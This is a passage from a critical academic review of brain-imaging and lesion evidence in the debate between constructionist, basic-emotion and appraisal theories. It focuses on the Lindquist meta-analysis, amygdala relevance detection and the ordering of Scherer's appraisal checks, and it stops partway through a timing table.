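No region met the standard for specificity, because every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. But the standard is so strict that a region specific to fear might fail it. Suppose a region responded only to fear, and each of 50 contrasts for other emotions had a 5 per cent chance of falsely showing activity there. The chance of at least one false positive would be 92 per cent. False positives are common in brain imaging, and a 10-millimetre radius easily includes a neighbouring structure.

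The pattern of selectivity is better evidence against the four claims. Noise could occasionally make a true anger region look active during disgust, but it would be unlikely to make the region selective for disgust while leaving anger undetected in the density analysis. The same goes for the amygdala and disgust, and for the cingulate and fear. These results don't depend on any region being completely inactive.

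Some commentators replied that nobody believed the four claims. Ross Buck, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, called the locationist view in the article a "straw man". Stephan Hamann of Emory University pointed out that he and others had shown in 2002 that amygdala activity rises with arousal in both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so few well-informed researchers would tie the amygdala to fear alone. Lindquist and colleagues said they had chosen the single-region version because researchers tested it most often. Both statements can be true, in which case the result removes a common working assumption but does not refute the more careful forms of basic emotion theory.

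According to one of these forms, fear and disgust might have separate groups of neurons within the same voxel. Lindquist and colleagues grant that imaging cannot exclude this, but they doubt it. They cite recordings from single neurons in the amygdala of rhesus monkeys, in which cells throughout the structure responded most strongly to other monkeys' screams but also responded to friendly coos and aggressive sounds. They also cite a 1978 study in which surgeons stimulated sites inside patients' brains and found that no site tended to evoke one category of experience more easily than others.

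Another form is Scarantino's view that each emotion could have a network of regions that also do other work. He gives the example of Broca's area, which researchers still call specialized even though it helps to prepare movements as well as produce language. He adds that everyday words such as "fear" may each cover several kinds of state, each with its own network. Sorting studies by those words would then hide the specialization.

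The article allowed that each emotion might have its own pattern of activity, but said that such patterns would count as support for construction if they were spread widely across the brain. Scarantino strongly disagreed, with some justification. If anger had its own distributed mechanism that produced the other changes seen in anger, then anger would itself be a cause, which constructionists deny. In their reply, Lindquist and colleagues conceded that a network assembled for the occasion could support a weak version of basic emotion theory if it was consistently and specifically active for one emotion. They had not looked for such patterns in 2012, but Wager and others did in 2015.

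### Evidence for general ingredients

Lindquist and colleagues also concluded that regions associated with general mental operations are active across many emotions. The pooled data showed activity in parts of the default network, which they link to conceptualization, and in regions they link to language and executive attention. Visual cortex was among the regions that appeared most often, even though they had not originally counted visual perception among the ingredients of emotion.

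Some of the brain activity in these studies could arise because experimenters tell people to remember, label and rate things. Lindquist and colleagues answer that every contrast subtracted a neutral condition, so the extra activity must come from the emotion, and they conclude that this activity is "integral to producing instances of emotion". That does not follow, because a frightening picture also holds attention better than a picture of a chair, and people probably think more about what it means. Both effects would survive the subtraction even if they were consequences of an emotion that had already begun. Hamann's commentary points out that imaging shows which regions are active during an emotion, and that only methods such as lesion studies and brain stimulation can show which regions are necessary for it.

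The team had taken a different approach in an earlier meta-analysis, led by Hedy Kober and published in 2008. It covered 162 studies of emotion and of general pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and ignored emotion labels. Kober and colleagues looked for regions that tended to be active in the same studies and used cluster analysis to sort them into six groups. The 2012 article matches these to the constructionist ingredients as follows:

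- a core limbic group and a lateral paralimbic group, for core affect
- a medial posterior group and a medial prefrontal group, for conceptualization
- a group for cognitive and motor control, for language and executive attention
- an occipital group, which handles vision.

The grouping is useful evidence because nobody imposed the categories of fear and anger on it. But cluster analysis doesn't show what the groups of regions do. Calling the limbic groups "core affect" is a reverse inference, and an appraisal theorist could as easily label them "relevance detection". The groups also matched the theory's ingredients only loosely, since two ingredients share one group and the visual group had no matching ingredient. By the time they replied to commentators, Lindquist and colleagues had added sensory perception as a fifth ingredient. This is a reasonable way to develop a young theory, but the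 visual group prompted the addition, so it can't also count as a successful prediction.

### Why Vytal and Hamann found differences

In 2010, Vytal and Hamann reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*. They analysed 83 studies from 1993 to 2008, many of which the 2012 article also included. Their method, activation likelihood estimation, replaces each reported peak with a small blurred sphere to allow for uncertainty about its location, then adds the spheres together into a map for each emotion. They compared each map with 5,000 random arrangements of the same number of peaks, then subtracted the maps from one another in all ten possible pairs. Each of the five emotions had consistently active regions, and each pair of emotions differed somewhere in the brain.

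The two teams made different technical choices. Vytal and Hamann combined studies of experiencing emotion with studies of perceiving it, because they wanted to find what all aspects of an emotion share. Their version of the method also did not correct for nearby peaks from the same study, so one study could count more than once in the same place.

The more important difference is that Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the other four, whereas Vytal and Hamann compared emotions in pairs. A region might, for example, be active in 50 per cent of contrasts for every emotion except anger, and in 20 per cent of those for anger. Comparing sadness with anger gives 50 against 20 per cent, a clear difference. Comparing sadness with the average of the other four gives 50 against 42.5 per cent, a difference that may go unnoticed. Activity in the region helps distinguish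 sadness from anger, but it would be odd to call it a sadness region.

Telling emotions apart in pairs is therefore a much weaker finding than specificity, and it doesn't require a separate system for each emotion. If the brain had three general systems, each more or less active, there would be eight combinations of high and low activity. Five emotions could each have their own combination, and every pair would differ in at least one system. A constructionist could call the three systems ingredients, and an appraisal theorist could say that they evaluate novelty, obstruction and control. Both theorists would expect anger and sadness to differ on average. Vytal and Hamann set out to test a stronger prediction, that each emotion has some regional activity that the others don't share, and pairwise differences can't establish that.

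Lindquist and colleagues make a similar point in their reply. They note that the same part of the left inferior frontal gyrus distinguished both anger from sadness and disgust from happiness. They admit that the peaks did not coincide, but say that the surrounding clusters overlapped. They found comparable overlaps in the insula, the basal ganglia and the amygdala.

Lindquist and colleagues also took the peaks that Vytal and Hamann had found for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and looked at which other regions' activity rose and fell with each peak in people at rest. If each emotion had its own inherited network, activity at its peaks should have tracked activity in a separate set of regions. Instead, the four sets largely overlapped, especially in the anterior insula, lateral orbitofrontal cortex, cingulate and thalamus. This is evidence against separate, stable networks for these emotions,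 but not against different patterns of activity within a shared network. They interpret the overlap as reflecting core affect.

Hamann instead argued that if two standard methods can lead to opposite conclusions, it is too early to say that meta-analysis supports construction. He also thought the comparison was uneven, because the basic emotion view required evidence of consistency and specificity, while the constructionist view required only that several regions be active across several emotions. He suspected that even if the data had revealed a region specific to fear, constructionists could have explained it by adding something fear-like to core affect.

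The 2012 article acknowledged the difference in strictness, and the reply defends it. Constructionists designed their theory to be flexible because emotional responses do vary, and they had predicted in advance that the same regions would appear across a range of emotions. A region found only in fear would have counted against their theory, but this prediction doesn't separate them from most appraisal theorists.

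### Core affect and the later test of positive and negative feeling

The 2012 meta-analysis revealed little about core affect because Lindquist and colleagues had dropped the contrasts of general pleasantness and arousal, and all the highly arousing emotions that remained (anger, disgust and fear) were unpleasant. The right amygdala responded to all three, but the cause could have been arousal, unpleasantness or both. Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, one from 2003 found no region consistently tied to positive or negative feeling, while another from the same year found several.

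Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues returned to the question in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (2016), with 397 studies and 914 contrasts. They compared three hypotheses. The first is that pleasure and displeasure are two ends of one scale, so that activity in some region rises or falls steadily from one to the other. The second is that they depend on two independent systems. The third is that a single flexible set of regions handles both, in different ways on different occasions. They found little support for the first two and concluded in favour of the third.

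Constructionists had proposed the flexible set of regions as the basis of core affect, so the result supports them over rival accounts of pleasure and displeasure. It is much weaker evidence against appraisal theory, because a mechanism that detects whether something matters, which is the first check in Scherer's model, would also be expected to respond to both good and bad things. Here too, separate neurons for pleasant and unpleasant events could share a voxel and look like one general region.

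### Scherer's objection and the reply

The original article discusses appraisal theory in only a few sentences, which group some appraisal models with basic emotion theory and cite a chapter that Scherer co-wrote as an example.

In his commentary, Scherer called this "a gross misrepresentation". Like Brosch, he holds that appraisal uses the brain's ordinary processes. His example is novelty detection, which researchers have long studied as part of ordinary cognition.

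He then argued that his own theory could explain each of the findings. The amygdala could detect relevance at a low level, the insula could represent the state of the body, and the orbitofrontal cortex could integrate the various components. He did not find activity in regions for categorization and language surprising either, because most theories accept that people often categorize and name what they feel. He also saw no special support for core affect. Nearly every theory of emotion includes pleasantness, so evidence that the brain processes pleasantness does not favour any of them. He added that a theory in which the amygdala detects what is important and the rest of the brain works out what it means "comes close to a rudimentary componential appraisal theory".

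The findings fit Scherer's theory, but he went too far in saying that they lend it further support. He had not shown that a different result, such as no activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, would have counted against his model, so his argument has the same weakness he saw in the constructionist one. He also complained that constructionists define "emotion" to include a conceptual act, which makes their claim untestable and denies emotions to infants and animals. Lindquist and colleagues accepted that, on their view, infants and animals have core affect but not anger or fear, and called this implication interesting.

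Scherer and his Geneva colleague David Sander had both protested the omission of appraisal models, and Lindquist and colleagues gave new reasons for it in their reply. They wrote that appraisal models typically lack targeted hypotheses about whether emotions arise in specific locations, in anatomical circuits or in general networks. They added that the models are hard to treat as one approach because they come in causal and constitutive forms. They considered the causal form closer to basic emotion theory and the constitutive form closer to their own theory.

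The first of these reasons amounts to conceding most of what Scherer wanted, because if appraisal theories make no prediction about location, the failure to find locations can't count against them. A table in the reply supports the same conclusion. It sorts the commentators by their positions on ten issues and places Scherer and Sander with basic emotion theory on several, including the idea that an emotion unfolds step by step. But it places Sander with the constructionists on location, the issue the meta-analysis tested.

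In their reply, Lindquist and colleagues also argue that if appraisals only describe the content of an experience, Scherer's predictions differ very little from their own, and they ask what the extra level of description adds. If appraisals are causes, they write, researchers must find out which set of terms works better, "our ingredients or Scherer's appraisals".

The 2012 database is poorly suited to that comparison. The researchers coded each contrast for emotion category, arousal, pleasantness, type of stimulus and task demands. They did not code whether the event was somebody's fault, whether it blocked a goal or whether the participant could do anything about it, so no analysis of these data could have linked a region to any of those appraisals. Sorting by emotion word also groups events that an appraisal theorist would separate. Lindquist and colleagues cite a study in which disgust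 at watching somebody eat repulsive food involved a different brain state from disgust at watching surgery. They also cite a study from their own group in which people imagined fear and anger in physical and social situations. Brain activity largely overlapped between the two emotions but differed between the two kinds of situation.

Researchers could code the old studies for appraisal variables. This might work for novelty, since Lindquist and colleagues already counted unusual stimuli when they discussed the amygdala. It probably wouldn't work for control, because nearly every study would get the same code. A participant lying still and looking at photographs of frightened strangers can't do anything about what frightened them.

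## Where the brain is said to detect novelty and relevance

The 2012 database could not show where the brain evaluates blame or control. In 2013, Brosch and David Sander looked for such evidence outside emotion research. Cognitive neuroscientists had for years scanned people while they noticed new objects, made mistakes or worked out who had caused a movement, and an appraisal theorist can count each of these as evaluating an event. From such studies, Brosch and Sander sketched an "appraising brain" with regions for five appraisal variables. They also asked whether the brain processes each variable automatically, which is hard to show with self-reports and reaction times.

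| Appraisal variable | Main regions | Is it automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | hippocampus, amygdala, parts of the prefrontal and temporo-parietal cortex | possibly, since the regions respond when people merely look |
| Relevance to concerns | amygdala | disputed |
| Goal congruence | anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; caudate nucleus for success | unknown |
| Agency | insula and motor regions for one's own movements; temporo-parietal junction, precuneus and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex for other people's | depends on how complex the action is |
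| Norms and values | anterior temporal lobe and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for norms; medial prefrontal cortex and striatum for values | possibly for values, probably not for norms |

The hippocampus lies beside the amygdala and is central to memory. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, supports deliberate control. The temporo-parietal junction is the area above and behind the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

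Brosch concedes that few of these studies took their hypotheses from appraisal theory, and that the researchers generally did not connect their findings with how emotions start. He also found hardly any imaging research on urgency or coping potential, and his map assigns brain regions to relevance and blame but not to coping potential. This is a serious gap, because coping potential separates anger from fear in Scherer's account of the shout in the street.

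### What the supporting experiments measured

Brosch distinguishes three kinds of novelty: objects you have never seen before, familiar objects you don't expect in that setting, and objects unlike anything you have come across. He links unexpected objects mainly to the hippocampus, which stores associations between things and their settings, and very unusual ones to the amygdala. The amygdala also responds to things that are merely new. In a 2003 study by Schwartz and colleagues, it was more active when people saw new faces than when they saw recently familiarized ones. All the faces had neutral expressions, so the study shows that the amygdala is sensitive to newness but not that newness starts an emotion. Constructionist theories also require the brain to notice new things, and constructionists had already attributed some of the amygdala activity in their meta-analysis to unusual pictures.

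For goal congruence, Brosch relies heavily on tasks that create a small conflict. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink color. The anterior cingulate becomes more active when the two answers compete or when people make a mistake, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex then increases control to prevent further conflict. This kind of conflict does not closely resemble the blocked goals that make people angry, so the connection with emotion depends on separate evidence that cingulate activity predicts bodily arousal and negative feeling.

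Brosch found only a few studies of events that help people reach a goal. In one, people learned a difficult task, and feedback that they had succeeded increased activity in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in reward. He suggests that this activity may be related to positive feeling, but people can also use such feedback simply to learn. He also notes that conservative and highly religious people show weaker cingulate responses to their own errors, and infers that they have a lasting bias in appraisal. They may instead have paid less attention to the task.

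Research on agency started with the question of whether you or somebody else caused a movement. A participant might move a joystick and watch a cursor that follows either their own hand or another person's. Brosch cites a meta-analysis of such studies in which attributing a movement to oneself involved the insula and motor regions. Attributing it to somebody else involved the temporo-parietal junction, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. He suggests that the brain compares the command it sent to the muscles with feedback from the senses and, if the two don't match, uses regions involved in thinking about other minds.

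The pattern changes when people explain social behaviour. In a 2010 study by Seidel and colleagues, holding somebody else responsible involved the left temporo-parietal junction, and holding oneself responsible involved the right. So you can't tell from activity in the junction alone whom a person holds responsible. Brosch concludes that the brain may appraise agency in different ways depending on how complex the behaviour is. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a single repeatable mechanism for appraising agency. Several of the regions linked to other people's actions also overlap with the default network, which constructionists assign to conceptualization. Neither line of research shows that working out who caused something produced an emotion.

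For norms, Brosch cites a study that linked the anterior temporal lobe to concepts of socially acceptable behaviour. A constructionist could cite the same study, since it concerns stored concepts. Brosch also cites a 2006 experiment by Knoch and colleagues that changed brain activity instead of only recording it. Participants received offers to split a sum of money and could reject them, leaving both players with nothing. After magnetic stimulation disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, participants accepted more unfair offers, although they still judged them unfair. The stimulation changed how they responded to a norm violation but not whether they recognised it. Brosch likewise treats this region as holding back impulses when people have to comply with a norm, which is different from detecting a violation.

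Part of the evidence on values comes from an experiment in which Brosch and his colleagues had people divide money between themselves and a charity. Those with egoistic values gave less and showed more activity in the amygdala and the ventral striatum, another part of the reward system, when they kept money for themselves. Brosch uses this experiment as evidence for two appraisal variables, compatibility with values and relevance. He can do so consistently because a person's values help determine what is relevant to them, but a measurement that fits both variables cannot show that the brain handles them separately.

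In Brosch's model, the amygdala makes a rough initial evaluation and, if the event seems relevant, boosts sensory processing and recruits other regions as the situation requires. Their results can return to the amygdala, along with information about the body from the insula, and the cycle repeats until the evaluation settles. Brosch suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, then represents the "affective meaning" of the situation, which he calls a conceptualization of the outcome. He takes this idea from a review co-written by Tor Wager, who also co-wrote the constructionist meta-analysis. The two theories describe this late stage in nearly the same way. They differ more about the beginning, where Brosch proposes that an evaluation starts the bodily response.

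### Five networks for the parts of an emotion

In 2018, Sander and colleagues placed appraisal within their scheme of five brain networks. They proposed that it takes place mainly in the elicitation network, and that its results drive the other four, which handle expression, action tendency, bodily reaction and feeling.

The expression network has three levels, which usually interact. If a friend grabs you from behind, you scream, which depends on the brainstem, particularly the periaqueductal grey. Your face may also take on a practised expression of alarm, which requires the basal ganglia and motor cortex. When you recognize your friend and smile, the frontal lobes help you replace the earlier expression with one that suits the situation. Some patients with brain damage lose voluntary expressions but keep spontaneous ones, while others show the reverse, which suggests that the two depend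 on partly separate structures.

The action tendency network prepares you for actions such as approaching, withdrawing or submitting. An older theory assigned approach to the left frontal lobe and withdrawal to the right. Sander and colleagues consider the evidence for approach stronger than that for withdrawal, and note that the pattern reverses in left-handed people. This is possibly because people usually approach things with their dominant hand, so the asymmetry may partly reflect control of the hands. The network probably also includes the basal ganglia and a direct connection between the amygdala and the motor areas.

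Sander and colleagues link the bodily reaction network to the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which represent the state of the body. They consider it inconclusive whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. In their account, a feeling emerges when activity in the other networks becomes sufficiently synchronized. The insula combines signals from the heart, lungs and other organs. The prefrontal cortex holds some of this information in working memory, and its ventromedial part evaluates the information in context.

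Constructionists can accept much of this. Sander and colleagues themselves point out that James Russell, a leading constructionist, lists nearly the same components of an emotional episode, including appraisal. They hope that mapping the networks will show whether the brain has modules for basic emotions or whether all emotions arise from the changing coordination of the five networks. Most appraisal theorists and constructionists expect the latter, so finding it would not decide between the two theories.

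The claim that elicitation drives the other four networks could separate the theories, but Sander and colleagues admit that targeted research on the elicitation network is "largely lacking". They mention the salience network, which includes the amygdala, anterior insula and dorsal anterior cingulate, but say that it is not an emotion network as such. They also mention parts of the default network involved in thinking about one's future well-being. As with agency, constructionists assign these default network regions to conceptualization. To show that the elicitation network drives the others, researchers would have to find that changes in it come before changes in the other networks and help to cause them.

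### Relevance detection in the amygdala

The amygdala's role is the most developed part of Brosch's model and the part that constructionists contest most directly. The amygdala responds to pleasant things as well as frightening ones, and helps people and animals learn about rewards. To explain this range, Sander and two colleagues proposed in 2003 that it detects relevance. They defined an event as relevant to you if it makes one of your major concerns more likely to be satisfied or harmed.

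Relevance in this sense depends on the person as well as the event. Bread, for example, matters more to someone who is hungry. Most imaging studies had compared different stimuli, such as snakes and flowers, without considering what their participants needed or wanted. A better test keeps the stimulus the same and changes the person's concerns. Brosch cites three studies that come close to doing this, covering needs, goals and values.

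In 2001, LaBar and colleagues showed people pictures of food. The amygdala responded more strongly in hungry participants than in satiated ones. This counts against any theory that says the amygdala reacts to fixed properties of a picture, since a photograph of a cake has the same colours and shapes for everyone. But hunger also changes the body, and a constructionist would say that hungry people are in a different state of core affect, which alters how they perceive food. Appraisal and constructionist theories therefore both predict the result.

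Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 by changing people's task instead of their bodies. Participants evaluated names such as "Hitler" and "Mother Teresa". When they judged whether each name was good or bad overall, both positive and negative names activated the amygdala. When they judged only how positive each name was, only the positive names did. Participants presumably found Hitler equally repellent in both tasks, so if the amygdala simply detected unpleasant or disturbing things, it should have responded to his name both times.

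This is the most informative of the three studies, but it shows relevance to a task the experimenters set, which is narrower than relevance to a person's own concerns. Changing the question did not make Hitler's name less important to anyone's life. The activity might also have followed the strength of the answer, because a positive name calls for a high rating of positivity and a negative name for a low one. Constructionists can also explain the result without a separate check of relevance. In their model, executive attention strengthens some representations and suppresses others, and a question about positive qualities could prompt it to do so.

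In the third study, the experiment on values and money, the amygdala was more active in people with egoistic values than in people with more altruistic ones when they had a chance to earn money. The same sum presumably mattered more to the egoistic participants, as the theory requires. But they probably also found it more exciting, and because the experimenters could not assign values at random, the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

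Together, the three studies are good evidence that amygdala activity depends on a person's current state and purposes. They count against the idea that the amygdala serves only fear, and against any account that explains its activity by the stimulus alone. They do much less to separate appraisal theory from constructionist theory, because Lindquist and colleagues also expect the brain's response to depend on the person and the context. Brosch's case is based on how active the amygdala was, so it doesn't show whether that activity came before or after a bodily response.

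### Does the amygdala start the bodily change?

*The role of the amygdala in the appraising brain* (Sander, 2012), a commentary on the constructionist meta-analysis, concerns the order of events. Lindquist and colleagues had counted the amygdala among the regions for core affect and tied it to salient sensations from outside the body rather than inside it. Sander agreed that the amygdala has a general function and is not specific to fear, but thought they had placed this function at the wrong point in the process.

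He starts from their definition of core affect as a mental representation of bodily sensations. He argues that something must produce a response in the body before the brain can represent it, so core affect can't explain how the response began. Relevance detection can, because it evaluates the event and sets off the bodily change.

Sander sees the same problem with conceptualization, which Lindquist and colleagues describe as a prediction about what caused a change in core affect. On his reading, a constructionist could say that the amygdala helps to work out the cause of a change already under way, whereas an appraisal theorist says that it helps to produce the change.

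The argument exposes a gap in any account that begins with an unexplained bodily change. But its first step is not yet justified, because the brain may represent a bodily state that has not occurred. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has proposed an "as-if" loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily response without the body having to respond first. Sander and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 article that, on current models, such a representation would be enough. If the brain can predict a racing heart and then produce one, core affect could change before the heart speeds up.

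Lindquist and colleagues reply that core affect and conceptualization influence each other in their constructionist model. Sometimes people interpret a feeling after it arises, as when they decide whether a sensation in the stomach is hunger or nerves. At other times, the situation brings a category to mind, and this changes core affect. This answers Sander's charge that constructionists can only explain a change after it has happened. It also brings their view closer to his, as does their appeal to learned associations.

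Lindquist and colleagues also appeal to two imaging studies by Barrett's collaborators. In 2010, Weierich and colleagues showed young adults photographs that varied in pleasantness, arousal and familiarity. The amygdala's response to novelty, measured by comparing new pictures with familiar ones, peaked higher and lasted longer than its response to unpleasant or highly arousing pictures. In 2011, Moriguchi and colleagues compared younger and older adults and found that the response to novelty had a similar peak in both groups but was briefer in the older one. Lindquist and colleagues conclude that the brain processes affect and novelty in the same circuitry, so the two are not successive steps. They write that the arousal the amygdala regulates can be experienced either as a feeling or as novelty.

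The conclusion about order does not follow, because one region can take part in two successive steps, which fMRI would blur together. The amygdala also contains many separate nuclei (one of the other commentaries gives the number as 15), so two processes in "the same" structure may use different cells. Scherer would also expect the amygdala to respond to novelty, because novelty is part of his relevance check. The two studies show that novelty affects the amygdala beyond the effects of pleasantness and arousal. Either side can cite that result, and neither study varied what the pictures meant for a participant's own needs or goals.

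### What happens when the amygdala is damaged

Hamann noted that lesion studies can show which brain regions are necessary for an emotion. Some evidence of this kind comes from patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that can leave calcium deposits in the amygdala on both sides of the brain while sparing much of the surrounding tissue. In another commentary on the meta-analysis, the memory researchers Staniloiu and Markowitsch report that these patients have difficulty judging the salience of new information and picking out what is worth remembering. They add that amygdala damage dampens emotional evaluation, while damage to the nearby septal nuclei can heighten it. One patient with septal damage could not bear to listen to a sad or unpleasant story because it felt overwhelming.

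Staniloiu and Markowitsch's evidence from healthy people fits a role for the amygdala in processing personal significance. In one study, the amygdala was active when people recalled real episodes from their own lives but not when they recalled fictitious ones. In another, it was more active when people recalled the attacks of 11 September 2001 if the events had been more personally relevant to them. Real and personal memories are usually also more emotional, so arousal could explain both findings. Staniloiu and Markowitsch see their work as support for the constructionist view that the amygdala integrates emotion with cognition, although Sander could cite most of the same findings as evidence that it detects relevance.

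Studies of other patients make it harder to treat the amygdala as a general source of feeling. Anderson and Phelps reported in 2002 that people with amygdala damage still had normal everyday patterns of positive and negative mood. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues asked three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a sense of suffocation. All three had a panic attack, compared with three of 12 people without brain damage. One of the patients, known as S.M., had earlier shown no fear when shown live snakes and spiders or taken through a haunted house.

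These findings challenge both theories. If the amygdala were necessary for core affect, the patients should not have felt such intense, unpleasant arousal. Nor should they have panicked about suffocation, a threat to anyone's survival, if it were necessary for detecting relevance. Both theories could still explain the findings. Lindquist and colleagues assign core affect to a set of regions, and the remaining regions may be enough to produce it. Sander and colleagues call the amygdala the core of a larger network for relevance, and allow that reflexes and other mechanisms can also start an emotion.

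The carbon dioxide experiment fits one part of the constructionist proposal rather well. Lindquist and colleagues had tied the amygdala to salient sensations from outside the body, and these patients feared an internal threat but not external ones. If the amygdala detected relevance in general, there is no obvious reason why damage to it would remove only the fear of external threats. The result therefore favours their description of the amygdala over Sander's, though only modestly, since there were only three patients and the disease may have changed how the rest of their brains developed. It favours construction as a theory of emotion even less, because an appraisal theorist could accept that the amygdala evaluates external events and that another structure evaluates breathlessness.

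Lesion evidence also has general limits, which Staniloiu and Markowitsch describe. A region may take part in a function in healthy people even if damage to it has no effect, and when damage does have an effect, other regions may be needed as well. Damage also destroys the tissue whose normal work researchers want to understand.

### Separating relevance from salience

Part of the disagreement is about words. Scherer complained that "salience", as Lindquist and colleagues use it, covers only one aspect of relevance. Some researchers call a thing salient if it is bright, loud, sudden or unusual, and others if it matters for what a person wants. If someone waiting for a medical result gets a garish advertisement and a plain white envelope from the hospital in the post, the advertisement is more salient in the perceptual sense, but the envelope is far more relevant.

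An experimenter could vary perceptual salience and relevance independently, so that both striking and plain objects are sometimes important to the participant and sometimes not. If the amygdala responded more to an important plain object than to an unimportant striking one, perceptual salience could not explain the difference. But constructionists seldom define salience that narrowly, since they include anything uncertain or otherwise important. In a 2012 article with Cunningham, Brosch himself used "motivational salience" for the influence of needs, goals and values on the amygdala. Once both sides define salience as importance to the person, it means the same thing as relevance, and no measurement can separate the two.

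Emotional intensity is a more distinct alternative to relevance. *Amygdala and Emotion* (2016) discusses a proposal by Bonnet and colleagues that the amygdala is an "intensity detector". If so, its activity should track how strong an emotion is, regardless of what makes the event important. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because relevant events usually produce stronger emotions. In 2018, Sander and colleagues still listed comparing relevance with arousal as a task for future research.

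Measuring arousal and statistically removing its influence is unfair to appraisal theory, because if relevance causes arousal, this also removes part of the effect of relevance. A fairer approach would use stimuli that matter for a task but produce little emotion. If the amygdala responded to them, emotional intensity could not easily explain the response.

Guex and colleagues came close to such a test in 2020, in *Temporal dynamics of amygdala response to emotion- and action-relevance*. They recorded from electrodes in the amygdalas of patients with epilepsy, who had to respond to some faces and abstract shapes and withhold a response to others. The researchers varied emotional expression and task relevance independently. The amygdala responded to emotional faces, and also to task relevance, even when the stimulus was an abstract shape. Abstract shapes are neither frightening nor especially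 exciting, so emotional intensity alone does not easily explain the result.

The effect of task relevance came later than the effect of emotional expression. This fits one part of Brosch's model, in which the amygdala first responds to simple or well-learned features and takes account of a person's current motives and situation only in later cycles. It is a problem for another part, in which the amygdala's first response evaluates relevance and can set off the emotion. If the first response does not depend on what a person currently needs or wants, it does not detect relevance as Brosch defines it. He comes close to admitting this in a footnote about the earlier recording he cites as evidence of a rapid response. He concedes that the researchers measured intrinsic pleasantness and not relevance to concerns, because they used emotional faces.

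Relevance to a button-pressing task also matters much less to a person than relevance to their health, money or friendships. Pessoa (2015) argues from research on rodents and people that the functions of the amygdala extend beyond emotion as traditionally understood to include attention and decision making. A response to a task-relevant shape could belong to these broader functions and play no part in starting an emotion. Constructionists also deny that any brain region has a single psychological function, so they can accept that the amygdala sometimes registers relevance without accepting that this is how emotions begin.

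Fear of public speaking is hard for nearly every account of the amygdala to explain. In another commentary on the meta-analysis, Glenn Weisfeld and Peter LaFreniere state that this fear is accompanied by reduced amygdala activity. A speech matters to the speaker and can produce strong arousal, so the amygdala should become more active if it detects either relevance or intensity. Weisfeld and LaFreniere suggest that it deals with bodily harm and not with embarrassment. Lindquist and colleagues could reply that a speaker waiting to begin is responding more to imagined events than to anything outside the body. That reply would fit their account of external sensations, but it fits less well with the amygdala activity researchers have found when people recall their own past.

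To test Sander's causal claim, an experimenter would need to record from the amygdala and the body at the same time. Participants might see the same plain symbol on every trial, with instructions that sometimes make it a sign of a real gain or loss and sometimes make it meaningless. If Sander is right, the amygdala should distinguish the two cases before the heart or the sweat glands do, and the size of its response should predict the size of the bodily change. A constructionist could attribute an early amygdala response to a prediction based on the instructions. But if the bodily change came first, or was just as strong when the amygdala did not respond, that would count against Sander's account of what the amygdala does. Guex and colleagues had electrodes in the amygdala, but they compared different responses within it and did not relate them to later bodily changes.

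## Whether the brain evaluates events in a fixed order

Scherer's riskiest prediction is that the brain settles four questions in a fixed order: whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders, and whether anything can be done about it. These checks could finish in 24 orders, and his model allows only one. By contrast, nearly any theory of emotion can accommodate an amygdala that responds to new or important things. *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology* (Scherer, 1993) listed sequential against parallel appraisal among six disputes that brain research might help to resolve.

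Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005), in *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion*, give several arguments for a fixed order. Detailed evaluation takes a lot of processing, so the brain should save it for events it has already found relevant. They also argue that the order is logical, because people can't judge whether they can cope with an event until they know what it involves, and they need still more information to judge an action against social norms. Newborns and most animals can detect novelty and pleasantness, while more complex evaluations appear later in both evolution and childhood. Sander and colleagues suggest that a single emotional episode follows the same order in well under a second.

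The checks can run in parallel, so only their "preliminary closure", the point at which a result is definite enough to send commands to the body and face, has to happen in order. This makes the prediction hard to test with electrodes, which may detect activity related to a check long before the check closes. An early brain response to a supposedly late criterion therefore need not refute Scherer's prediction, nor would brain responses in the predicted order necessarily confirm it. The best evidence would be the order in which results reach the body.

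### Novelty, pleasantness and relevance

Grandjean and Scherer (2008), in *Unpacking the Cognitive Architecture of Emotion Processes*, looked for a fixed sequence of appraisal checks in two EEG studies. They used emotional pictures in a version of the oddball task, in which rare stimuli interrupt a stream of common ones, and varied novelty, pleasantness, task relevance and goal conduciveness, which is Scherer's term for whether an event helps or hinders a goal. They reported that different checks had different brain states and produced results one after another. They also considered the data compatible with the early checks being automatic and the check of goal conduciveness taking more effort.

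Summaries differ on the exact times. Brosch gives 95 milliseconds for novelty, 160 for relevance and 400 to 450 for goal conduciveness. *Temporal dynamics and potential neural sources of goal conduciveness, control, and power* (Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer, 2015) gives 130 to 380 milliseconds for relevance and 250 to 380 for goal conduciveness, so the two checks overlap considerably. Its window for novelty starts at zero, before any signal from the eye could have reached the cortex, so that starting point can't mark when the brain detected anything new.

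Van Peer, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Sequential unfolding of appraisals*, focused on novelty and pleasantness, again using pictures in an oddball task. Novelty affected brain activity first, and how the brain processed pleasantness depended on those effects. The researchers also used a clustering method that groups activity by its timing and its distribution over the scalp. This method revealed two stages in the late response that conventional averages had hidden. There was an initial stage for new pictures, then a later one in which the brain evaluated novelty and strong pleasantness or unpleasantness together.

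The table shows when each group of experiments found effects, in milliseconds after the picture or feedback appeared. Gentsch and her colleagues ran the two gambling experiments.

| Experiment | Novelty | Pleasantness | Relevance | Goal conduciveness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 2008 (Brosch's figures) | 95 | not given | 160 | 400–450 | not tested |
| Pictures, 2008 (Gentsch and colleagues' figures) | 0–130 | 100–130 | 130–380 | 250–380 | not tested |
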